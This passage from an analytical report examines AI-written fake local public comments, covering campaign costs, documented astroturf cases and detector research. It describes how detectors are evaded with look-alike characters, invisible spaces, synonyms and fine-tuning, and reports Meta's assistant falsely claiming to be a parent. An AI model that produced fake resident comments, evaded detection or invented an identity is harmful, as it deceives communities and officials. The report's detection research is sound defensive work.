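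A network of 50 accounts is unrealistically small for X but quite plausible for a neighbourhood group. Someone could also afford to supply ten operators among 50 active members in a town. The biggest improvements, however, involved sharing posts, which most newspaper comment sections don't allow. The number of comments the operators attracted, a better guide to their success in a thread, did not change.

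The simulation also provides a rough price for automated work. Each round took about an hour on two graphics processors, so a full run used 100 processor-hours for 2,500 turns by individual agents. Assuming each processor rents for $2 an hour, a turn costs 8 cents and 500 turns cost $40. If agents did nine-tenths of the work in the table, the organiser would need about five hours instead of 48, and the month in one town would cost about $180. That is about 36 cents a comment, much closer to the cost of having a moderator read it.

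### What AI companies have caught

AI companies can see some campaigns while they are being prepared, because the organisers use the companies' models. The companies' reports confirm that people use chatbots to write comments in bulk, but they describe few campaigns aimed at anything as small as a town. None of the comment-writing operations in them clearly has all the properties of a swarm.

The closest case to the 500-comment example is a Kenyan campaign that Anthropic attributes to one person. This user had Claude write posts in batches of exactly 50, so ten batches would supply the imaginary town with comments for a month. The user told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous public opinion, and many praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic found no sign that the posts reached or influenced real people.

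Larger operations also attracted little attention. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites, with more than 250 X accounts commenting in support, to a French advertising agency. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response. The Chinese campaign about data centres did not seem to gain much genuine engagement either, according to OpenAI. Russian operators used ChatGPT to write comments for Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn, and their posts typically got few views. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian operation that combined planted articles with mass commenting.

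Results can vary widely even within one campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reports that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their influence on public opinion an open question.

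A campaign's small reach on X should reassure a town only a little. Both companies rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to six. Anthropic gave the Kenyan campaign a one. A campaign that took over the comments under one newspaper's planning stories would get the same rating, because it would never need to spread further. A comment in a short thread also faces less competition for attention than a post on X.

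Local campaigns may be common even though few cases have been published, because AI companies publish their most notable investigations and can't monitor models that people run on their own computers. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) describes a Chinese operation that used such models and thousands of fake accounts. It also employed hundreds of people, so even a well-funded state operation had not automated everything.

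Monitoring would barely affect a small campaign's budget. Musser modelled a company that detects misuse in about 0.2 percent of a model's outputs and bans the account each time. Over 500 comments, the organiser could expect roughly one ban, which would cost about $7 in lost working time at the wages in that study.

### Who would pay?

For a business with a financial stake in a council's decision, $1,220 is very little. If a favourable vote is worth $1 million to a developer, and we ignore the risk of discovery, the campaign pays for itself by raising the chance of winning by about an eighth of a percentage point. If exposure would also cost the developer $1 million, the campaign is worthwhile only if it adds more to the chance of winning than to the chance of getting caught. A prosecution like the one over the fake objections to the nightclub Heaven is therefore likely to deter a company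 more than any increase in the price of accounts.

A resident with strong feelings about a bus lane has much less money at stake, but can do the work in the evenings and already knows the town. The accounts and the text then cost about $13 in cash. Language models probably make the most difference to someone like this, who would previously have had to write 500 comments in 50 different voices.

Other clients can hire a firm. Anthropic traced the Malaysian platform to an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it, and the French agency's network changed its political positions to suit whoever was apparently paying. The Kenyan user ran the same process for shops as for politicians. Once a firm has built the accounts and software for large clients, targeting a town takes little extra work, and the firm can charge much less than the town's council or newspaper would have to spend to investigate.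 Hiring a firm also puts some distance between the client and the fake accounts, which reduces the risk that would otherwise deter a cautious business.

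## Where has local public opinion been faked?

Clients with money at stake in a public decision were buying fake support long before language models could write it. Recent campaigns still rely on many of the older methods, especially using real people's names, and it is often unclear what AI added.

### Before language models

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms in the United States, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received 22 million comments, of which around 18 million were fake, according to a Fast Company article reproduced in QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). One college student had sent millions of the fake comments. New York's attorney general fined "lead generator" companies that had collectively impersonated millions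 of real people. Some fake comments used the names of dead people and of two sitting senators, according to Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018).

These fakes were numerous but crude. Most repeated the same comment with a few key words changed, so researchers could filter them out fairly easily, according to GCN, a trade publication on government technology. About 800,000 apparently authentic comments remained, and the vast majority supported net neutrality.

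Organisers have also faked crowds in person. Many people in matching orange shirts came to support a proposed gas-fired power plant at New Orleans city council hearings in 2017 and 2018. The Lens, a local nonprofit newsroom, revealed in May 2018 that some were actors paid about $60 to attend or $200 to speak. A company called Crowds on Demand had recruited them for a public relations firm working for Entergy, the utility that wanted the plant. The council, which had already approved the plant, fined Entergy $5 million but let the project go ahead. At those rates, 40 silent supporters and ten speakers would cost $4,400, more than three times the estimated $1,220 for a month of synthetic comments in one town. Actors can also talk to reporters, as some of these did.

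The best-known manipulation of news comments in South Korea involved votes. Between 2016 and 2018, a political blogger known as Druking and his associates used a program called KingCrab to click "agree" or "disagree" tens of millions of times on comments on Naver, the country's largest news portal. Naver displayed popular comments first, so the group could choose which opinions readers saw without writing any. Courts jailed Druking and later Kim Kyoung-soo, a provincial governor found to have conspired with him. The campaign concerned national politics, but a local site that sorts comments by votes has the same weakness, and a few dozen clicks could reorder a short thread.

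### A test on Idaho's Medicaid plan

In 2019, Max Weiss, a final-year student at Harvard, tested whether a government website would accept comments written by a language model. Idaho wanted federal permission to change its rules for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and anyone could comment on the plan at Medicaid.gov. Weiss used an early OpenAI model to write more than a thousand comments of 75 to 100 words and a bot to submit them.

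Each comment was different. Most opposed the plan, but Weiss included some supportive and neutral ones to make the set more realistic. Some predicted that residents would be buried in red tape, others called the plan immoral, and a few described family experiences that the model had made up. The site blocked one of the internet addresses the bot used, but comments from the others kept getting through.

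GCN reports that the generated comments made up more than half of the 1,810 the site received, leaving only about 800 from everyone else on a plan affecting a state of 1.8 million people. Medicaid.gov is a federal site, but a local planning dispute can attract a similar number of comments. The Manchester application mentioned earlier drew at least 1,588 objections. Weiss withdrew the comments afterwards, so nobody learned how much weight officials would have given them.

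### Twenty thousand emails in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules about furnaces and water heaters. Manufacturers would have had to meet rising sales targets for electric models, from 30 percent in 2027 to 90 percent by 2036, and pay a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas model they sold. Households could have kept their gas heaters and bought new gas ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

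More than 20,000 emails arrived in opposition. Although the board serves a much bigger place than a town, agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that they could usually count the comments on an agenda item on one hand. The newspaper's investigation, which Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, used public records to establish that the emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

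CiviClick's role was already public because Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired the company, had boasted about the campaign in a sponsored interview, Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Klink said the aim was to get "real emails from real voters" and that CiviClick had guaranteed results. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its "database of advocates". Halfway through, the district amended the rules and staff objected that people were commenting on the old version, so the campaign started again. Klink said the second round produced three times as many emails as the first. If the total covers both rounds, the first produced roughly 5,000 emails and the second 15,000.

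If each sender wrote once, twenty thousand emails from a population of half a million is a response rate of about 4 percent. A determined campaign with a good contact list might achieve that honestly, so the number alone is weak evidence of forgery.

#### The staff's check

Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several others came from the same CiviClick email address but appeared to be from different people. The shared address may have an innocent explanation, since a mailing platform may send messages on behalf of its users. The thank-you email is harder to explain, and suggests that its supposed sender may not have read it before it was sent.

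The district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 of the people named as senders and asked whether they had sent the emails or authorised someone else to. Five replied. Two said they had, and three said they knew nothing about the emails. According to the Fast Company article, a Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four more people, who all denied sending anything. The Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, supported the rules, so the district's check is the better evidence.

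Some of the emails were probably falsely attributed. Someone who clicked a button on a campaign page months earlier might have forgotten doing so, but seven denials from nine people are hard to explain by forgetting alone. Nine answers are too few to estimate the share of false attributions among the 20,000 emails, and the district itself said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

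#### What did AI do?

The Los Angeles Times reported that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. CiviClick did not respond to the newspaper's questions before publication. Takemura reports that Clevinger later denied using AI tools in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers them to clients for personalising messages. CiviClick also denies sending any email without consent.

The company told Fast Company that its platform normally asks a supporter questions, such as how a tax increase would affect their budget, and then writes an email from the answers. It said it also uses AI to predict who is likely to respond to a campaign. If the supporter chose to send the email, it would be an ordinary AI-assisted comment rather than a forgery.

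Clevinger's earlier sales pitch makes the denial a little harder to accept. In the sponsored interview, he contrasted the "standardized form letters" of other platforms with CiviClick's personalised messages and "individual storytelling". Producing 20,000 individual stories takes either 20,000 people to write them or automation. But the automation could be much simpler than a language model, such as a program that combines ready-made paragraphs. Clevinger may also have exaggerated how personal the messages were.

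By June 2026 the district had examined the emails' language patterns and metadata (the technical information attached to each message) but had not definitively concluded that AI wrote them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Headlines about "20,000 AI-generated comments" therefore overstate the evidence. It matters more whether the people named as senders agreed to the emails being sent.

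#### Who paid, and did it matter?

Klink did not tell the Los Angeles Times who had paid for the campaign. Besides running his own firm, he is a partner at California Strategies, a large lobbying firm with more than 100 clients. One of them is Sempra, the owner of the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas), which publicly opposed the rules. Sempra therefore had a clear motive, but this does not establish that it or SoCalGas paid for the emails.

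The board was also under pressure from many other sources. Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades* (2025) describes "urgent" requests from SoCalGas employees for mayors and other officials to write, testify and pass resolutions against the rules. Some of the emails included the misleading claim that the rules would ban the sale of all gas furnaces and water heaters. When an official in Lake Elsinore forwarded the company a letter opposing the rules, an employee replied with enthusiastic thanks.

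A consultant for BizFed, a business group, drafted a letter that several local governments copied onto their own letterhead. The Orange County Council of Governments and the cities of Lake Forest and Loma Linda sent almost identical versions. The letters weren't forged, since real public bodies chose to send them, but the board received what looked like separate local opinions. The district said its staff had not known about the requests to send them. This comes close to astroturfing, and it required only a word processor. Klink later counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents.

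The board also faced legal threats. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings, and trade groups were suing the district over a related rule for larger heaters. In the weeks before the vote, the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, Bill Essayli, warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people also joined the board's meeting on June 6, in person or online. Many opponents worried about the cost of new appliances and the strain on the electricity grid, while other attendees supported the rules.

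The district had already weakened its October 2024 draft, which would have required every new building to have zero-emission heaters from 2026. Staff replaced that requirement with the gradual sales targets, which would have cut pollution by 6 tons a day instead of 10, and the board postponed its vote by six months.

The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. Two of the seven would have had to switch sides for the rules to pass. Insiders at the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, but the agency's spokeswoman could not say whether they had. Klink and Clevinger both credited the campaign, but they sell such campaigns and benefit if people think they work. The emails may well have changed two votes, but so might the threat of a federal lawsuit, or letters from dozens of local governments whose politicians board members knew.

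#### The calls for an investigation

In March 2026, 22 elected state and local officials asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a similar one in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) announced their letter. Takemura reported in mid-March that no formal investigation had begun. None appears to have become public since, although prosecutors often keep the early stages of an investigation confidential.

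Nastri told the board in March that the district was considering a more "aggressive" way to check the emails. By June, the district was considering a system requiring human verification for every comment. The rejected rules went back to a committee, which in March had no timetable for reconsidering them.

### Eighty-five emails in the Bay Area

The Bay Area campaign was much smaller, but the evidence of forgery is stronger. It targeted the board members of the Bay Area Air District, which regulates air pollution in nine counties around San Francisco. The Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) attributes it to the Common Sense Coalition, which is backed by the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron and other oil companies. The coalition used Speak4, a platform that, like CiviClick, advertises its use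 of AI.

The emails called for studies of the social and economic effects of the district's rules. The law already required the district to do these studies, so the request may have sounded more reasonable to the public than to the staff. The emails went straight to board members instead of into the public record. Outsiders saw them only because the Energy and Policy Institute, a fossil fuel and utility watchdog, obtained 85 of them through a public records request.

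The San Francisco Chronicle then contacted people whose names were on the 85 emails and confirmed that at least ten, or about 12 percent, had not consented. "This was forged. I never wrote the letter," said Anthony Clewis, a resident of San Pablo. Nobody has published an account of the other 75, so the true number could be exactly ten or much higher. Green (2026) writes in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that dozens of the letters did not come from concerned locals, which goes further than the Chronicle's count. As in Southern California, the involvement of a company that sells AI tools does not prove that AI wrote the emails.

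Green found in lobbying disclosures that Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Chevron did not comment, and a senior vice president of the council did not answer questions about the purpose of the money. The payment came after the forged emails, which dated from 2025 and which the Chronicle had exposed by March 2026, and there is no public evidence that the money paid for them. Green reports that the council was still campaigning against the district's rules on gas appliances that quarter, and the money could have supported that campaign.

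One of those rules would require households replacing a gas water heater to buy a model that emits no nitrogen oxides, which in practice is usually electric. In spring 2026, the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. The board agreed on November 4, according to the Bay Area Air District's *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026). The requirement will now start in January 2028, and the board exempted low-income owners and homes that lack enough space or electrical capacity.

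Opponents therefore won a delay, but the district kept the rule. The board's chair, Lynda Hopkins, said members had raised questions about cost in May, two months after the forgeries became public. By then they had good reason to distrust the emails, and new water heaters are expensive, so their concern about cost probably came at least partly from something other than the emails.

The Sierra Club and other groups want Bonta and three of the region's district attorneys to investigate who funded the campaign and whether it broke the law. No findings appear to have followed.

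### A pipeline in North Carolina

Soraghan (2025), in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*, reports that the seven commissioners of Forsyth County, North Carolina, received hundreds of nearly identical messages urging support for a gas pipeline project. The project would lay 24 miles of new pipe beside the energy company Williams's existing Transcontinental pipeline. Commissioner Dan Besse became suspicious when a message supporting the project arrived from an address beginning with "sexdemon".

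When two commissioners replied to the emails, their constituents said they had not sent them and knew nothing about them. Replying takes a minute, and it probably revealed more than studying the wording would have. But it worked because the messages carried email addresses that real constituents used. An organiser who invents residents and controls their email accounts could have a language model reply.

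Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement* (2025) traces the campaign to CiviClick. The explanations conflict. According to one, constituents sent the emails themselves through a web page and could check a draft first. But Mike Atchie, who works in community relations for Williams, told the commissioners that the company had engaged "groups" whose members had opted in because they supported energy infrastructure. When the commissioners pressed him, he did not confirm that every sender had agreed to the particular message sent from their address.

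A company might believe it had consent while the people named felt impersonated, if they had agreed only to support a general cause. Someone might tick a box in favour of reliable energy and months later be named as the author of a letter about a pipeline they have never heard of. The letter would still be falsely attributed, because that person never chose to send it. The same misunderstanding could account for some of the denials in Southern California, where CiviClick drew on a "database of advocates", but nobody has shown that it does.

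The emails themselves show little sign of AI. Their near-identical wording suggests a template, which a language model would have made unnecessary.

The campaign failed to persuade the county commissioners. They unanimously passed a resolution against the project on August 28, 2025, according to the Sierra Club's *Forsyth County Passes Resolution Opposing Transco’s Proposed Southeast Supply Enhancement Project* (2025). They asked the federal energy regulator to refuse approval unless it first examined the risks and alternatives thoroughly. Besse said that if the emails were meant to create goodwill, they had backfired. But the commissioners had other reasons to object, and they had no authority to decide whether the project went ahead. The county also asked the state to deny permits, but the state's environment department issued a water quality certification, with conditions, that December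 (North Carolina DEQ, *Southeast Supply Enhancement (Transco/Williams)*).

### Crossroads Solar in Ohio

Nobody has shown that AI played any part in the Ohio case. It belongs here because it most resembles the small-town example in the earlier sections, with a few dozen suspicious comments in a dispute where officials cared a great deal about local opinion.

Open Road Renewables wanted to build a 94-megawatt solar farm in Morrow County, Ohio. The decision belonged to the Ohio Power Siting Board, which has repeatedly refused solar farms when all the nearby local governments opposed them. Doug Herling, a vice president of the company, went through the public comments before the board's hearing in January 2026. He found at least 34, all opposed to the project, that appeared to come from people who had given a false name or falsely claimed to live in the county.

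Reporters for Canary Media's *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026) then looked up the names in voter records and an online phone directory. They could confirm only one person in the stated town, and a message to that person's email address bounced. They also found seven more suspicious comments that arrived after Herling began testifying.

The directories used in these checks miss some people, particularly those who have just moved or don't vote. Herling also chose the 34 because they looked false, so the reporters were checking only suspected fakes. Even so, it would be surprising if nearly all of them were real residents missing from the records. The company had an obvious interest in discrediting its opponents, but anyone could repeat the search.

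One of the comments read, "REAL PEOPLE THAT LIVE HERE DO NOT WANT THE SOLAR SCAM!" A person could easily write that without a language model. At five minutes each, one person could write all 41 suspicious comments in under three and a half hours. If a person did write them, the commenters were invented residents but not synthetic participants as defined here.

Herling also counted the comments again after removing those that were anonymous, duplicated or apparently false. More than 78 percent of the remaining commenters supported the solar farm, as did over 58 percent of those in Morrow County. Support was 44 percent in the three townships where the company wanted to build, so most commenters there opposed the project. But the margin was far smaller than the ten to one that a local campaign group had claimed, a figure that did not hold up under cross-examination.

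In March 2026 the siting board refused the permit. Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that the board acknowledged the suspicious comments but found substantial opposition regardless of them, relying heavily on the positions of local governments. The board's staff had recommended approval in early December, partly because Cardington township was still neutral. Three days later, a Cardington trustee changed sides, and the township voted 2 to 1 to oppose the project. The staff then reversed their recommendation. Under cross-examination, their witness could give no other specific reason for the change.

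The false comments may therefore have had no direct effect on the permit. Any influence they had was probably earlier and less visible. Herling testified that opponents had exaggerated the strength of local feeling and used misinformation to win officials over, which he called "bandwagoning". A trustee who believes nearly everyone opposes a project has a strong reason to vote against it. But the minutes record only that the Cardington trustee was unhappy with the staff report, and there is no evidence that he relied on the false comments.

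The company said it would ask the board to reconsider. Nobody has publicly identified who wrote the comments.

### Comment sections and neighbourhood groups

These four recent cases all involved formal decisions by public bodies. So did the London case in which a property company's chief executive admitted using AI to invent neighbours. That case is still the clearest proof that somebody has done this. There appears to be no equally well-documented case of anyone using AI to fill a local newspaper's comment section or a neighbourhood group with posts from invented residents.

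The closest case to a synthetic participant in a local forum was an accident. In April 2024, the Associated Press reported that Meta's AI assistant had posted a reply in a Facebook group for Manhattan mothers, including a false statement that it had a child in a New York City school. Facebook labelled the reply as AI-generated, so the assistant does not count as a synthetic participant. But the model generated a false local identity without anyone asking for one, which suggests that doing this deliberately would take little effort.

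People have deceived readers in local comment sections without AI. In 2012 it emerged that a senior federal prosecutor in New Orleans had been commenting under pseudonyms on NOLA.com, the local newspaper's website, about people his office was investigating. One of them, a landfill owner, had hired a former FBI language expert to compare the comments with the prosecutors' legal writing. In 2010, The Plain Dealer in Cleveland looked up the email address behind a username that had commented on criminal cases, and traced it to the account of a judge who was hearing some of those cases. The judge denied writing the comments.

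Neither method would work well against an invented neighbour, because a persona has no legal filings to compare with its comments and no real person behind its email address.

The lack of known cases is reassuring only if somebody would probably have noticed any that occurred. If organisers had run campaigns in the comment sections of 100 towns, and each had a 1 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that none would be known is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. The lack of known cases would then be weak evidence against there having been 100 campaigns. With a 5 percent chance of discovery, the figure falls to 0.6 percent, and the evidence would be good.

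Faked opinion is probably rarely discovered. The formal cases came to light because the comments carried names that could be checked and somebody had a reason to check them. A developer with a $98 million project did so in Ohio, and a watchdog that could use public records law did so in the Bay Area. The consultant in Southern California gave an interview about the campaign. Fakery is harder to discover in a newspaper's comment section, where commenters often use pseudonyms, no records law covers a private company's account data, and a moderator may have half a minute for each comment.

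The known cases also suggest that inspection is patchy. All four concern energy, a field with specialist news outlets and well-funded campaigners on both sides. A similar campaign about a car park, in a county where nobody reports on transport, would be much less likely to make the news. Energy companies and their opponents may also be unusually keen on these tools. Bloomberg reported in June 2026, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), that energy projects and green regulations had recently attracted high volumes of comments, often produced with automation and AI.

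There is also reason to think that paid campaigns really are less common in comment sections. A client who wants a permit gains more from 500 objections in the planning file than from 500 comments under news stories, because officials have to consider the objections. A consultant can also guarantee a client a number of emails, as CiviClick did for Klink, but would find it hard to show the benefit of winning an argument on a newspaper's website. Someone acting alone has no client to satisfy and may care a great deal about what the neighbours think. If synthetic participants are already common in local threads, many of them probably belong to people like this, whose campaigns are too small and cheap to leave much of a trace.

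### What is proved, alleged and unknown

| Case | Proved | Alleged or disputed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, 2017 | Around 18 million of 22 million comments were fake, and many used real people's names | – | Whether the fakes affected the repeal |
| New Orleans power plant, 2017–18 | Actors took money to attend and speak, and the council fined Entergy $5 million | How much Entergy knew | Whether the actors changed any votes |
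| Naver, 2016–18 | A group used software to vote on comments, and courts jailed its leader and a governor | The governor denied involvement | The effect on readers |
| Idaho Medicaid test, 2019 | A federal site accepted more than a thousand AI-written comments | – | How officials would have weighed them |
| South Coast air district, 2025 | More than 20,000 emails came through CiviClick; three of five people who answered the district knew nothing about theirs | Forgery on a large scale and the use of AI, both of which CiviClick denies | Who paid, how many senders agreed, and whether the emails decided the 7–5 vote |
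| Bay Area air district, 2025–26 | At least 85 emails came through Speak4, and the Chronicle confirmed at least ten without consent | That AI wrote the emails | Whether the other senders agreed, and the purpose of Chevron's later payment |
| North Carolina pipeline, 2025 | Hundreds of near-identical emails reached commissioners, who then unanimously opposed the project | Two commissioners said constituents denied sending them; explanations of how the senders agreed conflict | How many senders agreed, and whether AI had any role |
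| Crossroads Solar, 2025–26 | At least 34 opposing comments carried names or addresses that reporters could not fully verify; the board refused the permit | That the commenters were invented and misled local officials | Who wrote the comments; there is no evidence of AI |

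## Can synthetic comments be detected?

A moderator who suspects that a news comment is synthetic may have only a username and two lines of text to go on. Software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text works fairly well on long documents, but comments are much shorter. If most commenters are human, even a detector with a small error rate can wrongly flag as many human comments as it correctly flags synthetic ones.

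### Why short comments are hard to classify

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. Language models tend to produce likely words, so their writing is usually more predictable than a person's. These detectors score the predictability of each token (a word or part of a word), average the scores and flag the text if the average passes a threshold.

A score averaged over a few tokens varies a lot by chance, just as ten coin tosses can easily produce seven heads but a thousand almost never produce 700. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, calculated how this affects the false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly marks as machine-written. A threshold that gives a 1 percent rate on 200-token passages is 2.33 standard deviations above the average human score. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the length,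 so at 50 tokens it is twice as large. The same threshold is then only 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and 12.2 percent of human passages exceed it.

The calculation assumes that short and long human passages have the same average score. This held for Binoculars, a detector that compares a text's predictability under two related models. With a threshold meant to give 5 percent false positives at 200 tokens, it flagged 29.4 percent of human passages at 10 tokens. A simpler detector gave short human passages lower scores on average, so it flagged only 1 percent of them, but it also missed more machine text.

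Setting a separate threshold for each length corrects the false-positive rate but can't add information to a short text. With the rate held at about 5 percent, Binoculars caught 59 percent of machine-written passages at 200 tokens, 22 percent at 50 and 11 percent at 10. Flagging passages at random would catch 5 percent. The machine text came from two small, freely available models, so the figures for other models may differ. Janga and Zhan's formula implies that the simpler detector would need about 1,100 tokens, or perhaps 800 words, to catch 80 percent, and few comments on local issues are that long.

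False positive rates also depend on the kind of writing. At 50 tokens, the same threshold for the simpler detector flagged 13.2 percent of human passages from Wikipedia as synthetic, but only 0.8 percent from news articles. A threshold chosen on either can't be assumed to suit a neighbourhood group.

### XDAC, a detector built for news comments

*XDAC* (Go, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained on news comments instead of adapted from one made for longer texts. The comments were in Korean and averaged 51 characters, or 11 words. GPTZero, a commercial detector, did badly on them.

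To get comments that were almost certainly written by humans, the researchers collected 1.3 million from 135,000 Korean news articles in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT that November. Then they had 14 language models, including versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 and several Korean models, write a million more. They prompted the models to use informal language, emojis and small irregularities, and varied the sentiment among 69 shades. Some prompts also included the news story or existing comments. Safety filters or errors stopped about 12 percent of the requests.

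Four people who judged a sample of 210 comments thought humans had written 67 percent of the generated ones and 73 percent of the real ones.

Next, the team looked for differences that such readers miss, using methods that show which parts of a text most affect a classifier's decision. The generated comments relied on standard phrases, such as the Korean for "it seems". About 26 percent of the human comments contained double spaces, line breaks or similar formatting, compared with 1 percent of the generated ones. Nearly 23 percent of the human comments repeated a character at least three times in a row, as Koreans do to show laughter, compared with 4 percent of the generated ones.

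Standard language-processing software loses many of these clues because it treats spaces only as separators and handles long runs of a repeated character poorly. The team therefore converted spaces, line breaks and repetitions into symbols, including a count of each repetition. They also added 560 special characters and 300 telltale phrases to the vocabulary. They then trained KcBERT, an existing Korean language model, to classify the converted comments as human or generated.

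The usual measure of success is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are synthetic, and recall is the share of synthetic comments that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

XDAC had an F1 score of 98.5 percent, against 41.7 percent for GPTZero. An F1 score is high only when a detector catches most generated comments and is usually right when it flags one. XDAC caught 99.3 percent of the generated comments and wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of the human ones. Without the new symbols and phrases, it scored 95.3 percent, so most of its success came from training on comments. On comments of fewer than six words, its score fell to 94.1 percent. An English version scored 97.6 percent on social media comments, but the researchers say it needs much more testing.

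An F1 score from a laboratory test can be very misleading about a real comment section, because precision depends on the share of comments that are synthetic. With equal numbers of human and synthetic comments, XDAC's error rates give a precision of 97 percent. If only one comment in 100 were synthetic, the same error rates would give a precision of 28 percent and an F1 score of 43 percent.

### Counts from South Korea

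The team then ran XDAC on 5.24 million comments posted on Naver between January 2023 and August 2024. It flagged 108,132 of them, or 2.1 percent. The researchers singled out the 27,029 with the highest scores, about a quarter of those flagged, as the most likely to be machine-written.

It is hard to know how many of the flagged comments are really synthetic. At a false-positive rate of 2.6 percent, 5.24 million entirely human comments would produce about 136,000 flags, more than XDAC actually produced. A standard correction makes the problem explicit. If *q* is the share of comments flagged, *f* the false-positive rate and *r* the recall, the true share of synthetic comments is

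*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

With XDAC's figures, this comes to about −0.5 percent. A negative share is impossible, so the false-positive rate on Naver must have been lower than in the test. It could have been anywhere from zero, which would mean all the flags were right, to 2.1 percent, which would mean almost all were wrong.

The 27,029 comments are more likely to be generated because their scores are high. But they are only 0.5 percent of all the comments, so a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent at that stricter threshold would account for all of them. Go and colleagues note that these comments closely resembled known generated ones, but this is weak evidence because they had trained the detector to select comments with that resemblance. They also found accounts that seemed to use language models extensively. This is somewhat better evidence because random errors would be scattered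 across many users, though a person with an unusually tidy style might trigger the detector repeatedly.

A second Korean project, *A Case Study on AI Comment Detection Based on Large Language Models* (2025), covers that year's presidential election. The researchers trained a classifier on human comments about the 2022 election and on comments written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4. The classifier marked between 1.46 and 3.80 percent of the 2025 comments as AI-written. The researchers take this as a sign that AI interfered in the debate, and call the figure a minimum.

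The reported accuracy is more than 99 percent, which allows an error rate of up to 1 percent, a large part of 1.46 percent. The false-positive rate could approach 2 percent if half the test comments were written by people and nearly all the errors fell on that half. The table applies the correction above, assuming the classifier catches every AI-written comment.

| False-positive rate | True share if it flags 1.46% | True share if it flags 3.80% |
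|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| 2% | None | 1.8% |

The higher figure therefore probably includes some AI-written comments, while the lower one might be mostly false positives. The classifier may also have made more errors on the 2025 comments than in the test, because the candidates and slang had changed since 2022. On the other hand, it may have missed comments by models it had never seen. False positives raise the count and missed comments lower it, so there is little basis for calling the result a minimum.

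A simple way to check such counts is to run the detector on text written before modern language models were publicly available, since any flag there is almost certainly an error. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) does this with British and Swedish parliamentary documents from 2021 and 2022. The detector wrongly flagged only one full text in each country, though the error rate was somewhat higher for single paragraphs. Researchers could check the South Korean election classifier the same way, using comments from, say, the 2017 presidential campaign.

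### Comments designed to pass

Some of XDAC's clues would be easy to fake. A short program could add double spaces and repeated characters to every comment before posting it. Go and colleagues tested such tricks and found that XDAC remained more than 96 percent accurate when they added 20 repeated characters. Scattering typically human symbols throughout the comments reduced its accuracy more, but XDAC still outperformed a standard detector.

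Other edits are invisible to readers. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) tested web texts in which some Latin letters had been replaced with Greek or Cyrillic look-alikes. The detector Binoculars caught 75.5 percent of unedited machine-written texts but only 4.2 percent of these. Invisible spaces reduced the figure to 2 percent. Cleaning the text first, which a site can do automatically, reversed most of the drop. Cleaning did not help when someone had swapped words for synonyms, and Binoculars then caught only 14.5 percent.

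Models that don't write like chatbots are the more serious problem. Dawkins and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models produced tweets much like those of real people, also tested detectors. The best one distinguished ordinary GPT-4o tweets from human ones with 99.9 percent accuracy. After the model was fine-tuned, the detector's accuracy fell to 71.6 percent, on a test where guessing would score 50. Even that result required training the detector on text from the same model, which an organiser would have no reason to share.

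Ready-made detectors did worse. GPTZero's accuracy fell from 94.5 to 49.4 percent, no better than guessing. Training a detector on text from a closely related fine-tuned model helped only partly. Human readers weren't reliable either. The 250 people in the study were right 61 percent of the time about ordinary GPT-4o tweets and 54 percent about the fine-tuned ones.

Fine-tuning took between ten minutes and three hours and cost from three cents to $26, depending on the model. Even the highest price would add about 2 percent to the cost of the $1,220 campaign described earlier. The texts were English tweets. Dawkins and colleagues expect detectors to do better on platforms with longer posts, such as Reddit, but many comments on local news are no longer than a tweet.

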